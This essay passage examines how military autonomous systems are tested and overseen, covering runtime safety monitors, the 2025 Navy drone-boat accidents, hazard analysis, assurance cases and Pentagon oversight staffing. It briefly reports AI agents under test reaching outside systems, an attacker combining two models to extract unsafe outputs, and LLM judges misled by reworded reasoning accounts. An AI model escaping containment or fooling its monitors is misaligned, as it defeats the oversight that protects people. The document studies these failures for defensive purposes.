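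The protection a fence gives also depends on where its software runs. Lutz and colleagues describe a fence that the Navy's Atlantic Test Range adopted to keep uncrewed aircraft within a corridor between two areas of restricted airspace. The range wanted it to help the operator on the ground without adding a processor to the aircraft. This makes the fence easy to install, but it gives no protection if the link fails or the operator reacts too slowly.

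### The TACE Watchdog

TACE enforces its fence through the Watchdog, a program that runs on the aircraft. Before the flight, the test director sets the limits and chooses a response to each violation, such as circling at a safe point. During the flight, the Watchdog checks the aircraft's telemetry, which reports its position and motion, against the limits. If the aircraft violates a limit, the Watchdog cuts off the decision software and commands the autopilot directly. The director then decides whether to resume the test, repeat it under slightly different conditions or move on to another.

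The director or the safety officer can also add a no-go area while the aircraft is flying. The Watchdog is on board, so it keeps working when the link to the ground fails. When the link is slow, TACE sends safety messages first, so an emergency stop waits for at most one ordinary message to finish.

In an arrangement called runtime assurance, a trusted monitor watches a complicated controller that nobody fully trusts, and hands control to a simple backup when the vehicle nears an unsafe state. The team has to show that the monitor detects the danger in time and that the backup can recover from any state in which it takes over, but it doesn't have to predict everything the controller might do. This is much less work, because the monitor and the backup can both consist of a few rules that engineers can read.

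The backup needs a safe action to take, which depends on the vehicle. A truck can stop, but a boat that stops its engine drifts and may become an obstacle. Two aircraft that retreat to the same point may collide.

The Johns Hopkins team first flew TACE at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland, on a small research aircraft called the Unicorn. The engineers wrote scenarios to provoke the decision software into breaking rules such as no-go areas, a minimum distance from other vehicles and a maximum bank angle. At Edwards, testers ran ten scenarios of increasing difficulty. In one, two Lynx aircraft searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. One found it and signalled the other, which flew towards the target and came too close to its partner. Both aircraft then stopped searching and flew to different points to circle.

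Scheidt and colleagues call the result "guaranteed safe testing", which is too strong. The flights show that the Watchdog can intervene successfully in situations its designers prepared. Even if each of the ten scenarios at Edwards counted as an independent trial, ten successes would show only that the Watchdog is at least 74 per cent reliable, at 95 per cent confidence. Most of the case for trusting a monitor therefore has to rest on its simplicity and on large numbers of simulated runs.

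At Edwards, the team ran the Watchdog and the decision software on separate processors so that a crash in one could not disable the other. But the Watchdog still relied on telemetry from the aircraft it was guarding. Suppose the decision software directs the aircraft off the range on one flight in 20, and the Watchdog fails independently one time in 1,000. The aircraft would then escape on one flight in 20,000. If a GPS fault that gives both programs false positions lets the aircraft escape on an additional one flight in 2,000, the total rises to about one in 1,800. A ground radar, or a second navigation receiver of a different type, would reduce this risk more than a better Watchdog would. Containment can also fail in tests that involve no vehicle. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents under test had reached real outside systems.

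Interviewed by Barton (2025) in *Testing Without Being a Tester*, Bill D'Amico, who helped to develop TACE, considers automatic protection essential when the vehicles are out of sight, when a fast swarm makes many decisions at once, or when the link drops. He agrees that having a test director take over by hand might be enough for two slow aircraft on a simple task. He also suggests that a test of several vehicles may need four radio networks: one for the vehicles to communicate with each other, which can be jammed as it would be in battle; one to record what each vehicle knew and when; one for ordinary test data; and one for the safety monitor. A range with enough bandwidth could combine some of these, but the team must be able to jam the vehicles' network without losing the safety monitor's.

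### What an intervention does to the result

A monitor protects the range by ending a run before anyone sees what the system would have done. Suppose an autonomous truck attempts 50 deliveries. It completes 40 without help, fails on two, and triggers the monitor on eight. The team could report any of these success rates:

| How the team treats the eight interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 40 of 42, or 95% |
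| Counts them as failures | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Assumes they would all have succeeded | 48 of 50, or 96% |

Leaving out the eight runs in which the monitor intervened is the hardest choice to defend, because those were probably the more difficult runs. If the monitor will be used only on the test range, the results show only that the truck would have succeeded on between 80 and 96 per cent of these runs without it. If the army will field the monitor as part of the truck, the monitor is part of the system under test, and what happens after an intervention counts. If the truck recovered and delivered its load in five of the eight cases, its success rate is 90 per cent.

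An intervention can also affect the rest of the run. When the truck regains control, it is not where its planner had directed it, and the planner may treat the unexplained movement as wheel slip. A system that learns in service might learn to avoid the edge of the range, which would not help it anywhere else. Programming the fence into the planner in advance would prevent many interventions, but the team would then be testing a truck that plans its routes around a boundary that exists only on the range.

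Testers can reduce the information lost when a safety monitor interrupts a run by recording each intervention as a separate event. The log should include the time, the limit that triggered the intervention, the vehicle's position and speed, the command the decision software was issuing, and when the software regained control. TACE's ground station already shows who or what is in control, which limits the aircraft has violated and how far the response has progressed. With that record, the team can load the same state into a simulator, switch the monitor off and see how the run might have ended. The team can also run the monitor in the simulator without letting it take control, and log when it would have acted, to find out how often it intervenes unnecessarily.

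D'Amico also recommends repeating the live test to see whether the same behaviour recurs and the monitor detects it again. The team should then find out whether the algorithm failed, whether its model of the world was wrong, and whether the override worked properly.

The log is also evidence about system safety. If an aircraft makes 200 flights without leaving the range, but only because the monitor turned it back on 15 of them, then it headed for the limit on 7.5 per cent of its flights. It would presumably do the same in service, where the fence might not exist.

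### Two accidents off California

The US Navy had two accidents in the summer of 2025 while testing uncrewed boat technology. The tests did not measure how well the technology could protect a port.

The first happened on the afternoon of 23 June in the Channel Islands Harbor Marina, as a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of the harbour. The uncrewed boat's engine came on, and the boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that a preliminary investigation indicated the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy halted the activity and added safety procedures, but did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a malfunction had caused the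 command.

Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were …* (2026). The crews were supposed to keep the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea. According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. The software, from the defence company L3Harris, required the boat to stay at least 80 metres from every other object, which is sensible at sea but impossible on a short tow line. The boat pulled away, still attached, and crossed back and forth in front of the towboat.

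The captain had no way to take control. After he fell into the water, the drone turned and came towards him, and another captain steered his own boat between them. Manson says it remains unclear why the drone turned. L3Harris told Manson that the operator did not work for the company. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

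The second accident came in July, during a test to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat stalled and, while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave before it rode up onto the stalled one.

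The video is good evidence of what happened but shows little about why. Explaining the accident would require knowing whether the moving boat had detected the stalled one, what distance its software was supposed to keep, and whether anyone ashore could have stopped it in time. Reuters, citing one anonymous person with direct knowledge, attributes both accidents to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment.

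Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish that L3Harris's software caused the collision. The company says it stands behind the safety of its product.

### Hazard analysis of a command

An accident like the one in June can happen without any part breaking. According to Manson, the engine, the radio and the avoidance rule all worked as designed. A traditional failure analysis, which examines how each component might break, could easily miss such an accident.

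System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks at commands instead. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every command on the diagram, it considers four ways in which the command could be dangerous. Here is how the analysis might treat the command "switch on autonomy" for a boat that has to start its trial under tow:

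| Way the command can be dangerous | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the boat needs it | The crew releases the boat, which drifts into a shipping lane |
| Somebody gives it when it is unsafe | The boat starts to manoeuvre while under tow |
| It comes too early or too late | The boat starts just before the crew casts off the line |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Autonomy is still on when the crew reattaches the line |

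Finally, the team looks for the causes of each case and writes a rule to prevent it. For three of these rows, the rule might be that the boat cannot enter autonomy mode while a tow line is attached. A switch on the towing hook could enforce this, regardless of any command sent from the dock. The diagram would also have shown that the towboat's captain, the person nearest the danger, had no command that could stop the boat.

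Such a table is harder to fill in before an accident than after one, because the team has many commands to consider and may not think of the right example. The method also gives no probabilities, but it costs little compared with a capsized boat and needs no live test. The Department of Defense recommends STPA among other methods, as do the Air Force testers Livermore and Leonard (2020) in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*.

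### How much risk is acceptable when nobody is aboard

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies to account for autonomous systems, so that testing is more efficient. It concedes that losing a large system would still cost money and disrupt operations, but argues that the risk to human life is different when a vehicle has no crew.

Testing before a system is known to be safe clearly makes sense for cheap vehicles. Suppose a six-week safety review would cost a programme $100,000 a week in delay and prevent two crashes of a $20,000 drone. The team would spend $600,000 to save $40,000. If the drone can't reach anybody, the team should skip the review and accept the crashes.

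The Department of Defense lists several practices that make safety harder to achieve, including a "fly-fix-fly" approach, in which engineers repair safety failures only after they occur, and adding safety monitors late in development. It also lists a "fail fast" culture, whose impatience produces fragile systems that fail in dangerous ways. Livermore and Leonard call "fail fast" an important principle for testing autonomy, but they disagree with the Department less than it seems, because they mean that developers should get feedback on performance as soon as possible. A failure in a simulator on the first day provides that feedback without endangering anyone.

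The department's warning is strongest for rare hazards, such as the cable across a landing site, which hundreds of random missions could easily miss. Repeatedly flying, crashing and fixing vehicles will remove the common faults but leave rare ones that soldiers will encounter in use. The programme therefore still needs hazard analysis, even if the range can accept losing vehicles. The CNAS argument justifies accepting more damage during a test, which is a matter of test safety, but not accepting less evidence about system safety.

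In the June accident, the uncrewed boat threw a man into the harbour, which also complicates the argument about human life. This doesn't refute CNAS, which claims only that the risk is different, but it does show that a relaxed rule should count everyone the vehicle could reach, including tow crews, mechanics and rescuers. A range could then relax its restrictions once a boat is alone on open water and keep them strict during launch, towing and recovery, when people have to be close to it.

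Losing an empty vehicle can also do harm beyond the loss of the equipment. The Department of Defense warns that visibly unsafe tests can make people reject systems that the armed forces need. Reuters reported that the Navy office buying the boats was under review after a series of setbacks, and that the Pentagon might restructure or close it.

D'Amico, who once ran a gun range, rejects the common complaint that overcautious ranges are always to blame for delays. But he favours experiments with an even chance of failure, if the team runs them safely and learns from them. He admits that this may be difficult when sponsors almost always require success.

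## What can be claimed from incomplete evidence

After the trials, testers have to tell an official what they can claim from the results. An assurance case sets out their reasoning so that the official can check it. It has three parts: a claim about the system in use, the relevant evidence, and an argument for why evidence from test conditions supports that claim.

Richard and colleagues worry most about cases that have claims and evidence but no sound argument linking them, because such cases look complete. A programme can run every required test and file every result without anyone asking whether the test conditions resemble the mission.

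### A case for one truck on one road

Suppose an army wants to run an uncrewed truck between two depots, along eight kilometres of gravel road closed to other traffic. The truck will run only by day, on dry ground, with visibility of at least 200 metres and at no more than 10 metres per second. The main claim is that it can do this job without a driver for the next three months. The team divides this into four smaller claims:

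| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck completes at least 95% of its trips | 59 trips in a row without a failure | The team drew the times and loads at random from the planned schedule | All the trips took place in spring, before the summer dust |
| It stops for at least 99% of people on the road | 299 approaches to dummies, with no collisions | The dummies varied in clothing, posture and movement | Real people sit in the shade or change direction |
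| It stays on the road or stops | 200 deliberate steering faults, after each of which the safety monitor stopped the truck | The monitor has its own navigation receiver, so a fault in the main one doesn't mislead it | Jamming could affect both receivers |
| The truck in use matches the tested truck | A check of software and settings before each trip | The truck cannot start if anything differs | The check misses worn brakes and scratched lenses |

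The figures of 95 and 99 per cent come from the zero-failure formula, at 95 per cent confidence.

Writing the case down exposes a problem with the claim about people. The trials rule out failure rates above 1 per cent, but not lower ones. If people step in front of the truck 100 times in three months, the evidence is consistent with an average of up to one collision in that time. Another 299 clean approaches would only halve that figure. A fence that reduced the encounters to two would lower it from one to 0.02 without further trials, so changing the job helps far more than extending the trials.

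Doubts about the individual claims also add up. If the team thinks each of the four claims has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20 per cent.

### Ten claims about AI agents

In August 2026 Richard and colleagues published a study of how much confidence current testing can justify in AI agents for command and control, the work of directing and coordinating forces. They screened 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test that the methods rely on, keeping only those stated or directly implied in a method's description. They also interviewed a dozen specialists.

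This produced eight assumptions in four groups, all of which AI agents weaken. For three of the groups, Richard and colleagues asked what a tester would need to establish for the reasoning from test to use to survive, and arrived at ten claims:

| Group | What current methods assume | What testers would need to show instead |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can bound the system's behaviour, list its inputs and list its connections | The agent has a bounded mission; testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if its result looks acceptable; software checks high-consequence actions against rules before the agent takes them |
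| Stability | Repeated trials come from one stable process; results stay valid until someone declares a change; the objective stays fixed | Testers can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation; they can find its cause and judge whether it was justified; corrections reach every part of the system in time |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Testers have measured how the whole departs from its parts; they can observe the messages between agents; they can trace failures and the spread of errors; they can detect new capabilities or goals |
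| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | Not assessed |

Richard and colleagues find that published methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system works. They think narrower claims can still be supported: that the agent has a bounded mission, that testers can judge the steps it took as well as the result, that software enforces certain rules while the agent runs, and that testers have measured how much its behaviour varies between runs. None of these claims comes from the composability group. In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, two AI models each complied with under 3 per cent of an attacker's harmful requests, but the attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining them. This result is one reason for caution about claims in that group.

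Even the narrower claims depend on immature methods. For example, developers use another AI model as the judge when an agent takes too many steps for people to review. Richard and colleagues report that such a judge can change its verdict when someone rewords the scoring instructions. Rewriting an agent's account of its reasoning, without changing its actions, can raise the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using these judges for exploration and sorting rather than certification.

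The study is a review of documents, not a field trial, and its interviewees came from the researchers' personal contacts. It excludes rule-based systems and conventional machine learning, so its findings don't transfer directly to vehicles. A truck with fixed sensors and no memory between trips, for example, satisfies several assumptions that an agent breaks. The study also makes no claim about supervision, which is a serious gap because governments routinely promise human oversight of these systems. Richard and colleagues left it out because the evidence would have to come from studies of human operators, which their review did not cover.

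### What a proof adds

For rules that software enforces, mathematics can replace some trials. Formal verification proves that a model of the software has a certain property in every state the model allows. Suppose the truck must never cross a stop line at the end of the road. Let *D* be its distance from the line, *v* its speed and *a* its braking rate. It can stop in time as long as

*v*² ≤ 2*aD*

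Ten times a second, the software checks whether this condition would still hold if the truck drove on until the next check. If so, the truck drives on, and otherwise it brakes. The condition holds at the start, when the truck is standing still. Driving on keeps it true, because the truck drives on only when the check passes. Braking also keeps it true, because each metre of braking reduces both sides by 2*a*. The condition therefore always holds, so at the line, where *D* is zero, *v* must be zero.

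Those few steps cover every speed and distance, which no number of trials could do, but they assume the truck brakes at the rate *a*. Suppose the team set *a* to 2 metres per second squared, and the truck starts braking 25 metres from the line at 10 metres per second. On mud that allows only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 50 metres and stops 25 metres past the line. The proof is still valid, but the braking rate in its model is wrong for that road.

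The team still has to run trials, but now only to find the lowest braking rate on any surface in the operating envelope and how accurate the truck's position and speed readings are. The truck can also measure its braking on every trip and stop work if the rate drops.

Proof helps less with perception. A team can prove that the truck brakes whenever its detector reports a person, but not that the detector reports every person, because nobody has a mathematical definition of how a person looks to a camera. Richard and colleagues see a similar gap with agents, since a commander's goal in ordinary language isn't specific enough for a mathematical proof. They would use formal methods for the limits of a mission. In one design they describe, engineers prove before deployment that a policy for permitted actions is sound, and software checks each proposed action against it as the agent runs.

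### Declaring an operating envelope

The truck's case applies only to dry ground, daylight and good visibility. Declaring this envelope lets testers say how much of it they have sampled, as developers of self-driving cars do. Richard and colleagues doubt that the method will transfer easily to command and control, because an enemy's possible actions are harder to list in advance than weather and road types.

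If fog closes in halfway along the road, the truck is outside its tested conditions. A visibility sensor can detect the fog and the truck can stop, which is fine on a closed road but perhaps not under fire. The truck has no sensor that detects whether the army has reopened the road to traffic, so the dispatcher has to know this. For each condition in the envelope, the case should state which sensor or person must detect a breach and what happens next.

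Some breaches will go unnoticed. If the truck leaves its envelope on 5 per cent of trips and one in five of these breaches goes unnoticed, it will run undetected in untested conditions on 1 per cent of trips. There is no evidence about how often it will fail on those trips.

A narrow envelope also makes the truck less useful. If conditions are suitable on 70 per cent of days, a truck that completes 95 per cent of its trips on those days delivers about two thirds of the loads the depot needs, and the army still has to find drivers for the rest.

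### Certifying one task at a time

Armies qualify people for particular tasks, and officials can do the same with machines. They might approve the truck for the depot run and require a new assurance case before it joins a convoy or carries wounded soldiers. If someone gives the truck an unapproved job on the same road in the same weather, its sensors will detect nothing unusual. Whoever assigns the job has to notice that it is unapproved, unless the software blocks jobs that are not on the approved list.

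Officials should define tasks by their consequences as well as by the action. In a scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent recommends two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A certificate for "reassigning units" would cover both, and a tester who treated them as equivalent might try only the harmless one. A better certificate would let the agent propose the first kind by itself but require an officer to review any reassignment that leaves a force exposed.

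### Fielding in stages

In staged fielding, an army starts with a few vehicles and adds more as results come in. Suppose a fault appears on one trip in 300 and each truck makes ten trips a day. Three trucks would make 900 trips in a month, which gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. The fault would appear once every ten days on average. If the army started with 300 trucks, the fault would appear about ten times a day before anyone understood it.

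Each new stage usually brings new roads, weather and users, so the system may face conditions that the previous stage didn't cover. The official who approves the expansion has to notice this, and an overall success rate won't help. Results sorted by condition would show, for example, that none of the 900 trips took place in rain.

Supervisors are supposed to catch problems within a stage, but Richard and colleagues cite research showing that operators pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable. If an officer accepts 99 per cent of an agent's recommendations, the agent may be very good or the officer may have stopped checking. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence for giving the agent more authority. Richard and colleagues propose recording each rejection and its reason. A test team could also insert a few wrong recommendations during an exercise and count how many the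 officer catches.

### Monitoring and expiry dates

Monitoring in service provides evidence about conditions that no trial included, but it can be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the truck's failure rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. If the team investigates whenever it counts ten or more failures in 100 trips, it will investigate needlessly about 3 per cent of the time while the rate is still 5 per cent. After the rate doubles, it has only a 55 per cent chance of counting ten or more failures in the next 100 trips. With a lower threshold, the team would detect the change sooner but have more false alarms.

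A project that plans to rely on monitoring also has to decide, before fielding, who will do it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects for a report published on 14 October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common this is among the more than 300 under way, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

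Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen twin for agents that change in service. The twin is a copy of the system exactly as testers certified it. The team periodically gives it a sample of the fielded system's live inputs and compares the two systems' results. A growing difference shows that the fielded system has changed, but not which of the two is right. The twin does not help when the environment changes, because both copies could fail in the same way on an unfamiliar obstacle.

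Expiry dates on evidence guard against changes that nobody has noticed. Suppose that unnoticed changes important enough to invalidate the case occur at random, on average once a year. The chance that none has occurred after *t* months is e^(−*t*/12), which is 78 per cent after three months and 61 per cent after six. A team that wants to keep that chance at or above 80 per cent would have to renew the evidence after about two and a half months. Nobody knows the rate of such changes, but a team that makes even a rough estimate has to justify the date it chooses.

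Evidence can also become invalid after an event, such as a new agent joining a group. The group's earlier results may no longer hold, even if the new agent passed its own tests. Officials can approve a limited range of minor changes in advance so that these don't trigger a full review, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices.

Under an expiry rule, whoever is responsible for the date has to notice when it passes and needs the authority to take the truck off the road. A commander who is short of water will want an extension, so it would be safer to leave the decision to extend to someone outside the unit, who should state in writing which doubts the army is accepting.

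### The people available to test

Renewing evidence requires people to carry out and oversee tests. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the armed forces' operational tests and is independent of the officials who buy the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the director's office. The office had 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

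The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, add up to 30 positions in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare group, which would presumably cover a cargo truck, went from 19 positions to 5. The office also oversaw fewer programmes, 173 in fiscal year 2025 compared with 265 the year before, but the number of programmes per authorised civilian position still rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. These figures include administrative staff but leave out military personnel, so they show the direction of the change more reliably than the actual workload per person.

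Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Staff have an interest in the size of their office, but the counts of positions and programmes don't depend on their opinions. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Military Times (2026) points out that the auditors identified a risk but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault.

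The report covers all kinds of weapons, but one finding is especially relevant to autonomous systems that the Pentagon wants quickly. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route. Its staff feared that the services could use that route to avoid tests required by law.

Outsiders can also now check less of the evidence. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the office has removed all its public reports from its website and that members of Congress have objected.

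The Pentagon's division for responsible AI is also short of staff. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), GAO's October report found that the division had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February. Of 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and to charter the related working council, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

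### Learning in the field or testing first

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that autonomous systems will be tested in exercises and, when possible, in combat. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the preparations under the name Project Agincourt, set out the acquisition plan in a letter of 19 October. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," they wrote. MeriTalk reports that the command is due by 1 October 2027 and that the letter gives no start date for operational testing.

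There is a good case for learning through early fielding. No range can fully imitate an enemy who adapts, and ordinary soldiers use equipment in ways that engineers don't expect. Delay also leaves soldiers with older equipment, and software can change before a long trial ends. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes an earlier GAO report that supports part of this argument. The report called for repeated rounds of testing during development, with testers involved early and users consulted throughout, but it did not recommend combat as a substitute for testing. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

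Combat produces poor records. When a drone disappears, the unit may not know whether the enemy jammed it, shot it down or had nothing to do with it. Competitions can reward luck. Suppose ten competing drones all have a true success rate of 70 per cent, and each flies 20 missions. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will succeed 17 or more times, a rate of at least 85 per cent. A commander who buys the winner expecting that rate will be disappointed, because its true rate is still 70 per cent. If the plan includes another 20 missions with the winning drone, they would probably reveal this.

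Lack of independence is another problem, because an organisation under orders to field systems quickly has a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force will handle operational testing as well as training and deployment. A Senate proposal, which was not yet law, would also give a new robotics command its own operational test authority.

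Military Times reported that Hegseth defended the faster approach in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense if the worst outcome is that the Pentagon wastes money on a drone nobody wants, but when a system has an undiscovered fault, the soldiers who use it bear the risk.

Whether to field a system early should depend on who would be harmed by a failure and whether users would notice the fault. If a cheap reconnaissance drone gets lost, the unit knows it has lost a drone, so early fielding is reasonable. An autonomous truck that fails to stop for one person in 100 could run for weeks without a visible problem and then kill somebody who never agreed to the experiment, so independent testers should examine it before it is fielded. They would also make early fielding of the drone more informative by choosing the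 measures of success in advance and collecting records of every mission, including those where the drone did not return.
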